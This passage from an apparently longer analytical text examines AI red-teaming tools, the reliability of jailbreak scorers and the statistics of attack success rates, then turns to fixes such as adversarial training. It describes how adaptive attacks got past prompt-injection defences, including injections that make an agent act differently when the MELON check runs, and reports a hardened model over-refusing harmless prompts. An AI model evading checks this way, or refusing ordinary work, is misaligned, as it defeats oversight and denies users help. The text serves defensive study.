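OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools it described as "trusted by over 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies", or more than 125 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives a much lower figure of "30-plus". That figure comes from Promptfoo, which said in July 2025 that over 30 Fortune 500 companies were running its paid platform in production and that more than 125,000 developers used the free version.

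Both figures could be correct. They are eight months apart, and a company might be said to "trust" the tools because one engineer had tried the free version. The lower figure is clearer because it refers to paying customers who use the platform regularly. Neither shows how many of a company's AI systems Promptfoo tests, and both come from businesses that benefit from a large number.

Public counts are easier to check but mean even less. GitHub, which hosts most of these projects' code, lets users star a project, roughly like bookmarking it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) collected star counts and release dates on 9 November. The last two rows below, for Counterfit and Arsenal, use older counts.

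| Tool | Owner | Stars | Latest release or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 26,998 | October 2026 |
| garak | NVIDIA | 9,967 | October 2026 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | 7,447 | November 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 4,777 | September 2026 |
| Counterfit | Microsoft | 942 | October 2023 |
| Arsenal | MITRE and Microsoft | 85 | August 2023 |

Counterfit had 842 stars in March 2025, well after its last recorded change, and its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI shows 942. People evidently still star the project although nobody maintains it, and the entry includes no note about the lack of maintenance.

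Downloads have the opposite fault, because they can count the same user many times. A team that rebuilds its software 20 times a day and reinstalls the testing tool each time produces 100 downloads in a working week. A bank that keeps an internal copy for all its developers may produce one. Neither stars nor downloads show whether anyone tested a deployed system, read the report or fixed anything. The table is decent evidence that interest has moved from classifiers to language models and that several tools have active maintainers, but it is poor evidence of how widely the tools are used.

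### When a model developer owns the tool

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, whose customers test applications built on models from several developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in companies, and continue the open-source project. The Next Web reports that more than 248 people had contributed to Promptfoo and that, according to Promptfoo's website, teams at Anthropic and Google used it. Those teams may be less willing to contribute to a competitor's product.

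The owner decides which attacks to add first, which ones run by default and how the report presents the results. A small change to any of these could make one company's models look safer than another's without anyone falsifying results. OpenAI also has an interest in Frontier passing the tests sold alongside it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool in this way. Eight months after the announcement, Promptfoo still had its permissive licence and was issuing new versions, so outsiders can inspect the code and start a separate version if they dislike the changes. These protections cover only the open-source code, so customers of the paid platform have to take more on trust.

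The purchase could also increase testing. A company that would never seek out a red-teaming tool may well run one that comes with the platform it already uses. OpenAI presumably knows about attacks on its models that outsiders don't, and could add them to the tool. The benefit is probably largest for companies that test nothing now. A company choosing between two developers' models would do better to compare them with a tool that neither developer owns.

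Few such tools are left. NVIDIA owns garak, and Microsoft owns PyRIT. Three of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index lists have been sold or have agreed to a sale, though to software and security companies rather than model developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes Inspect, but that framework is for evaluating models and agents in general, not just their security.

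### Tools for the US military

The US defence department has paid for its own package of older attacks. IBM Research built the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or HEART, with the department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that develops software for testing AI. Its documentation describes HEART as a curated subset of the original toolbox. HEART adds guides, records for checking the quality of an assessment, and an application for people who write little code. It also follows a common set of interfaces, so engineers can combine it with the programme's other testing tools. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a 2025 talk, lists drones and surveillance among HEART's intended uses.

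HEART suits its users better than Counterfit suited most companies. Test engineers inside the department examine a model before deployment, and a military buyer is in a good position to demand the model's internals from its supplier. With those internals, gradient-based attacks become practical, at least as a worst-case test. HEART was still available in May 2026, but as with Counterfit, that does not show how often anyone uses it.

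DARPA, the department's research agency, runs a second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It starts from DARPA's view that published attack results may not reflect what would happen in a real operation, because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, from the news site ExecutiveGov, describes the aim as an exemplary red team for autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

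SABER's scope is nearly the opposite of the commercial market's. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the program to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect, and excludes language models. But the program allows attacks that tamper with the computer running the model, so a red team does not have to fool the model through its camera.

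The programme was still at an early stage in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a contract award to BAE Systems on 1 February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts the contract's value at $3.9 million and says the company will develop attack techniques and tools for assessing AI on the battlefield. Results from exercises with real vehicles would help answer a question that laboratory papers leave open if DARPA publishes them, but much of that work may stay secret.

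### Testing what the tool contains

Testers who rely on a tool tend to test for the attacks it includes. Counterfit's page, for example, lists every attack in the tool, including 19 attacks on text dated from 2017 to 2021. These were built for models such as film review classifiers, and most of them swap words or characters until the model gets the answer wrong. None is a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so a tester could run all 19 against a company's email assistant without learning whether a hidden instruction could make it send out private files.

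Counterfit's list of attacks includes model stealing but not data poisoning, the most common worry in Microsoft's survey. The omission is reasonable in a tool that attacks finished models, but a manager who reads a report with no findings may not know that the tool didn't test for poisoning.

A catalogue of attacks can also widen a test. Thirty-one of Counterfit's 50 image attacks are simple edits, such as blurring, cropping or changing the proportions. Phishers used similar edits on company logos. A researcher looking for a publishable attack would probably ignore such edits, but a tester who runs the whole list will try them.

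What a tool can observe also limits testing. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, examines how well PyRIT can test AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. PyRIT does not model an agent's permissions or carry out its actions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can keep administrator rights after they should have ended. PyRIT can tell the model that its temporary rights have expired, ask it to open a restricted database, and score the reply. If the model agrees, the tester learns that it can be persuaded to try. But PyRIT does not check the access controls outside the conversation, which determine whether the database would let the agent in.

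According to the same evaluation, PyRIT has no official curated library of attack patterns, so users have to develop their own data sets, although an earlier passage lists ready-made libraries among PyRIT's features. If the first statement is right, PyRIT's users are limited more by their own knowledge of attacks than by Microsoft's choices. An experienced team may prefer that, but a beginner would probably do better with a ready-made library.

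A tool with a long list of attacks may still test for a narrow range of weaknesses. Agent Security Index credits Dreadnode with more than 70 attack strategies and 600 transformations of a prompt, which makes at least 42,000 combinations if every transformation works with every strategy. Rewording or encoding a request in hundreds of ways is useful against a filter that looks for particular phrases, but it won't reveal that an agent has access to a payroll system it never needed.

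Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that automation built for scale has to rely on broad, predefined strategies, which leaves less room for tactics suited to a particular system. They base this mainly on content moderation, where automated systems removed pictures of breastfeeding that broke no rules and missed hate speech in Myanmar. They would rather have experts write the attacks and use software to generate variations. The comparison with content moderation is sensible, but they did not test any red-teaming tools, and nobody seems to have measured how much a tool's catalogue changes what its users look for.

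The effect could be worse when many companies run the same free scanner, because they will all tend to overlook the same things. An attacker can download the scanner too, see what it covers and try attacks it doesn't cover.

### Attackers can use the tools too

Criminals and government hackers have used conventional testing tools for years, including pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for red teams. In 2018, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand listed PowerShell Empire, one of the two tools that Counterfit imitated, among five publicly available tools seen in attacks around the world. Ready-made tools save attackers work. They also make the culprit harder to identify, because many other people use the same software.

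There is much less evidence about tools that attack AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) mentions a recent CrowdStrike claim that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used AI agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If that is accurate, attackers are willing to automate. But the claim describes attacks carried out by AI, and does not show anyone using garak or PyRIT to attack a company's chatbot.

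Attackers may have little need for these tools while handmade jailbreaks circulate freely on forums. The tools should also be easier to detect than gradient-based attacks, which an attacker can compute on a private machine. Many of garak's prompts are fixed and public, so a company that runs a chatbot could search its logs for them. Telling criminals apart from researchers and curious customers would be harder, and no provider appears to have published a count of each group.

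The usual argument for publishing attack tools is that they help defenders more than attackers. Most of the attacks are already public, and a system's owner can test before release, inspect the internals and fix what the test finds. The owner can also turn off query limits, which might block an outsider long before the end of an attack like the one on Crucible that took 614 requests. Mulla and colleagues recommend both query limits and monitoring for automated probing, but neither protects a model that anyone can download and attack on their own computer.

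This defence assumes that the owner runs the tool and can fix what it finds. An attacker can try a new module the day it is released, while a company that tests once a year may not run it for months, and some of the weaknesses it finds will have no known fix. A fixed list of old jailbreaks gives attackers little they can't already find on forums, but a framework that composes new attacks is more useful to both attackers and defenders. For now, the tools probably help attackers less than they help the companies that run them, mainly because attackers have easier methods.

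## What a tool's result does and does not measure

Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attacks to a company's chatbot and reports that 67 succeeded. The chatbot might have failed only 20 times, but a manager could easily read the report as 67 failures. The reported number depends on how the tool recognises a success, how often it repeats each attempt, which attacks it contains and what the testers set out to find.

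An attack success rate can be the percentage of attempts that succeed or the percentage of requests that get through at least once. If a tool sends each of 100 forbidden requests ten times, and 50 of them get through once, the rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of requests. Both figures are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

### When most reported successes are false

In the example, 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. The tool's scorer correctly flags 90% of the successes, or 18 attempts, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 failures, or 49 attempts. Only 18 of the 67 reported successes, about a quarter, are real, even though the scorer classifies 949 of the 1,000 attempts correctly.

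If the company then fixes the chatbot so that no attempt succeeds, the next scan will still report 50 successes, and the fix will seem to have removed only a quarter of the problem. On a much weaker chatbot, where 400 attempts succeed, the same scorer would flag 360 real successes and 30 false ones, so 92% of its flags would be right. False flags distort the results most on well-defended systems, because more of the attempts are failures that the scorer can misjudge.

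Testers who know the scorer's error rates can work backwards. Let $s$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = rs + f(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is very sensitive to $f$. If the scorer wrongly flags 6% of failures instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 0.8%, and at 4% it rises to 3.1%. Estimating $f$ to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 hand-checked failures. It is much less work to read all 67 flagged replies and a sample of the others to look for missed successes.

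### How scorers make mistakes

Besides word lists and trained classifiers like garak's, scorers can be general-purpose language models with instructions to act as a judge.

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, checked the scorers in garak, PyRIT and two other free tools: Giskard, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on computer code. They ran the tools against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. The results describe versions from the second half of 2024. These are the figures for jailbreaks against GPT-4o:

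| Tool | Prompts | Reported success rate | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

A company that ran only Giskard would have concluded that GPT-4o resisted most jailbreaks, while one that ran only garak would have concluded that more than half of them worked. The scorers' errors are too small to explain the whole gap, so the tools' choice of attacks must also matter a lot.

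The largest error in the study, 26.4%, came from garak tests that tried to draw out the model's biases, where the reported success rate was only 23%. Brokman and colleagues say this corresponds to misjudging 37% of successful attacks. They rate PyRIT's scorers as the most reliable, but some of their figures can't be right. They give an error of 0.1% for one PyRIT test with 20 prompts, even though a single mistake would produce an error of 5%. These entries are probably fractions printed as percentages, and if so, PyRIT's narrow lead over Giskard disappears.

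Scorers fail in different ways. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even in a reply that agreed to write unethical content. A garak rule required a colon after a name and misjudged a reply that left it out. A language model judging for PyRIT identified harmful information in a reply that began with a refusal, but still scored the reply as a refusal. In Giskard, a language model failed a chatbot that had correctly refused to help with hacking, based on a made-up requirement that the chatbot give users a way to report problems.

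Newer measurements are not much more reassuring. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one classifier and three small language models on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. The counts below follow from the published error rates:

| Who decides | Real successes found | False flags | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three people | 270 | – | 45% |
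| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

Every row uses the same replies, so a researcher could report a success rate of 3% or 53% just by changing the scorer. The study did not tune the judges' instructions or include a leading commercial model, which might do much better.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the scorer's precision, the share of its flags that are right. For the classifier, this turns 53% into 44%, very close to the human figure. But precision depends on how many attacks succeed. The classifier wrongly flagged 52 of 326 failures, or 16%. If it did the same on a system where 2% of attempts succeed, it would report about 18%, and the correction would reduce this only to about 15%. The formula above does not have this problem. (The classifier would probably make fewer errors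 on such a system, since most failures would be plain refusals.)

Gao also added harmless text around harmful replies. A single sentence of refusal at the start changed the language models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, but changed the classifier's in fewer than 1%. This weakness is worrying because a chatbot can begin with a refusal and then comply. But a short suffix computed with the gradient-based method GCG changed the classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 replies.

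### Scorers on the difficult cases

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including the same HarmBench classifier, on replies to five kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 replies. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

However, another automated judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are common and easy to score. The "coin flip" result therefore applies to the doubtful cases and is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy over a whole scan.

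The paper is inconsistent about how often the first judge was right. It gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also reports fewer replies at each higher level of the five-point harm scale. That is possible only if most replies were harmless, which means that people rejected most of the first judge's flags.

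Repeated attempts produce more false flags. In the best-of-N attack, a program tries up to 10,000 randomly changed versions of a request and counts a success if the judge flags any reply. Even a judge that wrongly flags one failure in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 failed tries. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-N had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They advise testers to collect several flagged replies for each request before declaring success. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

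Adaptive tools that use the scorer to guide their next attempt may learn to raise their score instead of breaking the system. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues saw this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) when they trained a model to make another model produce a target phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

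People also have to agree on what counts as a success. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions it gave would not work. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six scorers, counts partial successes as successes. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot can write working malware needs a stricter rule. Prompt injection is often easier to score, because the tool can check whether an AI agent sent the email or deleted the file.

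### Chance and repeated runs

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, an unsafe chatbot can pass a short test by luck. Suppose that a company will release a chatbot if it behaves safely in at least 8 of 10 runs of a test, and that its true rate of safe behaviour is 70%. If the runs are independent, the chance of passing is

$$\binom{10}{8}0.7^8\,0.3^2 + \binom{10}{9}0.7^9\,0.3 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.38$$

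A chatbot that should fail therefore passes 38% of the time. If the company requires 80 safe runs out of 100 instead, the chance falls to 1.6%.

| True rate of safe behaviour | Chance of at least 8 safe runs in 10 | Chance of at least 80 safe runs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 1.6% |
| 75% | 53% | 15% |
| 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.9% |

With ten runs, a developer could also make a change that has no effect, rerun the test, and go from failing to passing. This is much less likely with a hundred runs, unless the system is close to the threshold.

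Perfect results also leave room for doubt. Ten runs will all be safe about 5% of the time if the true failure rate is 26%, and so will a hundred runs if the rate is 3%. A 3% failure rate may be acceptable when the risk is an occasional mistake by an honest user, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

Repeating one prompt 100 times gives a precise estimate of how the system responds to that prompt, but that could be the only prompt it handles well, so the tester also needs to try different ones. When the attack itself is a random search, the tester has to repeat the whole search, because another run may find something the first one missed.

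### Why a clean scan can mislead

Even with a perfect scorer and unlimited repetitions, a clean scan shows only that the attacks in the tool failed. Most of these are fixed in advance, like garak's stored prompts, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and redesigns the attack to get around it.

Some defences for image classifiers appeared to work because they disrupted the gradients that the attacks used, even though inputs that fooled the model still existed. Researchers usually call this problem "obfuscated gradients", after a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

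The toy detector from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose its owner adds a step that rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before calculating the score. A tiny change to a feature now usually leaves the score the same, so the gradient is zero, the fast gradient sign method doesn't change the file, and the tester reports that the attack failed. But moving the three features by 0.1 (down, up and down) still lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.1, as before. An adaptive attacker finds this change by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient.

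Poorly tuned attacks caused similar false confidence. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no manual tuning. One uses no gradients, so it can break many defences that only hide the gradient. A researcher using it could no longer make a defence look good by choosing a weak attack or a bad step size, and readers could compare results from different papers.

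AutoAttack improved research, but it set only a minimum standard. A defence that fails it is broken, but an attack designed for a particular defence may still break one that passes. Language models don't have an equally dependable suite. Nasr and colleagues say that automated attacks on language models are slow, expensive and less reliable than those on image classifiers, and that skilled people routinely do better.

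### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

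There were four kinds of defence. Some added instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Others trained the model on known attacks, used a separate detector to filter suspicious text, or relied on a test that the attacker supposedly did not know about. Nasr and colleagues chose attack methods to suit each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning (which rewards an attacking model for progress) or a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts.

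Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The search reached 96%. Many successful injections presented the malicious task as a necessary step in completing the user's request, so the two did not obviously conflict.

MELON, which uses a more ingenious hidden test, also failed. It runs the AI agent once as normal, then again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. In one setting, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without details of how it works. With those details, the search succeeded 95% of the time, because it found instructions that told the agent to behave differently when summarising.

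The difference between static and adaptive testing is clearest in results from AgentDojo, a simulated office where AI agents handle tasks such as email. The static test used a single published template, while the adaptive test ran a search of up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
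| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini got a perfect result in the static test without any defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the scenarios. A company that added PromptGuard and ran the static test could have credited the detector with a result that the model achieved without it.

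The table also suggests that calling these defences useless goes a little too far. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although its results vary considerably between runs and Nasr and colleagues ran it only once per scenario. PIGuard lowered the rate for both models, but Gemini's score for useful work fell from 74% to 39%, which few companies would accept.

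Jain, Hartmann and Li give another reason not to rely on single prompts in *Adaptive Adversaries*. In their 21 scenarios, an attacking model adapts its approach over several rounds based on the defending model's responses. When they counted only the first message, the attacker's success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a scanner that stopped there would have found almost nothing.

### What human attackers added

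Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people because it sets the best result of a large group against one run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two. The contest is good evidence for including people in a test, but it does not show that one hired tester would outperform the search.

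With MELON in place, the share of submissions that succeeded fell from 11.1% to 0.4% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. People still broke the defence, but it could help a company that notices and blocks repeated attempts. For another Gemini model, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added. A detector is unlikely to have made the attacks easier, so the change may reflect who took part and how long they kept trying. The contest's automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

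Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. A defence that an expert can beat in a week might still be adequate for a business whose system holds nothing worth a week's work.

### How instructions shape what testers find

Testers tend to find what they are asked to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others defined each category of harm in detail.

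They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to cover three types of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI agent followed each version to attack five language models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones.

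Naming one particular harm instead of a broad area reduced the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%, but raised it for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%. Requests for notoriously dangerous things may trigger a model's strongest refusals. Testers can't assume that more detailed instructions will produce more findings.

The attackers were AI agents, and human attackers might respond differently to the same instructions. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the 22,500 attacks might suggest, because it comes from comparing only five original exercises. Another difference between the exercises with examples and those without could explain the gap. One language model scored all the replies, and its errors matter more when the differences are only a few percentage points. The study still gives good reason to publish the instructions with the results, since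 without them a reader can't tell whether few findings reflect a safer system or a narrower search.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public red-teaming exercises and found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A long list of successes can therefore come from one well-known weakness, while harder attacks remain untested.

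### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safe without doing much to protect them. All six exercises they examined found harmful behaviour, but none led the developers to withhold the model. The developers described ways to reduce the harm, but often in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether those methods had worked.

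The charge is limited because Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies had made public, and they accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. They also found that every exercise revealed problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. A developer who finds a harmful behaviour and fixes it does not need to cancel the release.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people and systems around it. They call red teaming "performative" if the organisation has no process for turning the findings into fixes. By this standard, a crude scan that gets a serious fault fixed can be more useful than an excellent adaptive test whose report nobody acts on.

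Simple tests do find serious faults. In the AgentDojo results, one published template succeeded in 30% of the scenarios against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer about to connect that model to a company's email could have found the problem with almost no effort, and so could an attacker. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past every detector they tried.

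One confirmed successful attack in such a test proves that the system has a weakness, even if the attack is old, but a clean result proves only that the system resists attacks its developers could have looked up. GPT-5 Mini's result was 0%, yet a search could still break it, typically with 58 queries when it succeeded.

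## How a test finding leads to a fix

Once a tester confirms that an attack works, the system's owner can block the input, retrain the model on attacks, limit what the system may do, or redesign it. Quick fixes tend to stop little more than the reported attack. A more thorough fix usually makes the system less useful to honest users.

### Blocking the input

A filter is usually the quickest fix because it doesn't require changing the model. Suppose the owner of the toy detector bans the altered file from the first section, which has the feature values 0.3, 0.7 and 0.0. The attacker then changes the first value to 0.31. The new file is not on the banned list, and its score only rises from −0.1 to −0.08, so the detector still classifies it as "harmless".

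A filter that looks for a pattern will catch more variants than one that looks for exact copies. But it is also a detector, and Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried. Blocking is still worth doing during an attack, since it slows the attacker and gives the owner time to work on a better fix.

### Retraining on attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

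$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's search from the first section. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over examples drawn from the data $D$. The developer then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize this average worst-case loss.

One round on the toy detector goes as follows, taking the loss on a malicious file to be simply the negative of its score.

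1. The training program picks the malicious file with features 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1.
2. It keeps the weights at 2, −1 and 3 and searches for the worst change of up to 0.1 per feature. The result is the altered file (0.3, 0.7, 0.0), which scores −0.1.
3. It keeps the altered file fixed and adjusts the weights to raise that score. With this loss, the gradient step adds a multiple of the file's features to the weights. If the multiple is 0.5, the new weights are 2.15, −0.65 and 3.
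4. It discards the altered file and moves on. When it returns to the original file, it searches again, because the worst change may be different for the new weights.

The altered file now scores 0.19, so the detector catches it, and no other change within the limit can lower the score further. Real training averages over a batch of examples in each round and runs for many thousands of rounds.

Danskin's theorem guarantees that training on the worst input found for the old weights will improve the worst case for the new ones, if the function is sufficiently smooth and the search finds the true worst case. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked examples fall steadily.

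### What adversarial training costs

The inner search takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training round with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their best model trained on 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set, and classified 74% of attacked images correctly.

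More computing power will not easily close the gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, but the exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond anything they ran. In a small study, they also found that people correctly classify only about 90% of attacked images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the models' apparent weakness therefore comes from $\varepsilon$, the crude limit on how much an attack may change a picture.

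The second drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after normal training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. The toy detector shows how this can happen. A harmless file with the features 0.2, 0.5 and 0.0 scored −0.1 before the round of training above and scores about 0.11 after it, so the detector now classifies it as malicious. Further rounds on harmless files would push the weights back, but might remove some of the protection.

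The protection also depends on the attacks used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks on the fast gradient sign method with a large $\varepsilon$. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes this one-step attack produces, but had no resistance to an attack that took several steps. Training on the stronger attack worked much better, but it still doesn't protect against larger changes. If an attacker moves the toy detector's first two features by 0.2 and the third by 0.1, the retrained detector scores the file at −0.09 and lets it through.

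For language models, the inner search looks for jailbreaks, and developers often test the trained model with the same kind of jailbreak. *CHASE* (2026) gives the example of R2D2, a method that trains a model on GCG suffixes and then measures its resistance to them. A good result is weak evidence of how the model would respond if asked to play a role. *CHASE* instead uses reinforcement learning to discover attacks, and reports broader protection than training on fixed templates.

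The *CHASE* model refused more than 70% of harmless prompts in some categories, including figurative language and safe requests framed as games or stories. It answered more than 60% of harmless factual prompts, but may still have refused many. *CHASE* defends this pattern on the grounds that jailbreaks mostly rely on fiction and role play. Such refusals might be acceptable for a bank's help desk, but not for a writing assistant. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) attributes them to harmless prompts that lie close to malicious ones in the model's internal representation. It proposes giving less weight in training to the malicious prompts that most resemble harmless ones, but concludes that resisting attacks without over-refusing remains difficult.

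### Limiting and redesigning the system

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted text may produce any output, including private information from its input. The owner can then limit the harm a bad output does. For example, requiring a user's approval before an email assistant sends a message may not stop a hidden instruction from manipulating the model, but it lets the user stop the assistant from emailing private files to an attacker. The approach fails if users approve everything out of habit, or if customers bought the product because it acts without approval. The assistant can also still show the user a malicious link.

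In one case, Microsoft's red team found that a video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. A specially made file could cause the server to send requests to internal systems. The product's owners updated FFmpeg to remove the fault. They also moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which should reduce the damage from any future fault.

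Redesign can remove a weakness altogether, but testing usually happens too late for redesign to be easy. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* attributes the most expensive safety failures mainly to early design decisions, such as giving an agent access to a tool without working out what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, the company has built most of the system. Microsoft's Clarity tool is meant to get developers to discuss these decisions earlier. It asks them about their plans before they write code, has several AI reviewers look for possible failures, and stores the decisions alongside the code. The announcement gives no measurements of Clarity's effect.

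### Who owns the fix

At Microsoft, the red team's task ends once it identifies a risk, and product teams have the staff and budget to deal with it. This split makes sense because product engineers know their own code, and testers can judge a fix more independently if they did not write it.

The split works best when the weakness is in something the product team controls, like the video component. Prompt injection is harder to handle because the weakness is in the model while the harm occurs in the product. The product team can add a filter or remove a permission, but only whoever controls the model's weights can retrain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need several mitigations, so one finding can require work from two teams or even two companies. The fix chosen may therefore depend more on who has the budget than on what would work best.

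A finding can stay in the report because no team has the resources to fix it. The red team has no mandate to do so, and the product team may reasonably regard it as the model developer's problem. The product then ships with a known weakness. Sometimes that is the right decision, since a fix can cost more than the likely damage, but then a named person should accept the risk and set a date for reviewing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many findings product teams fixed, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

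Fixing a problem found in testing is simpler when one company controls the whole process. Microsoft both built and tested its Phi-3 language models, and it alternated between red teaming and repairs for several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle. They recommend repeated testing partly because a mitigation can introduce new risks.

### RAMPART

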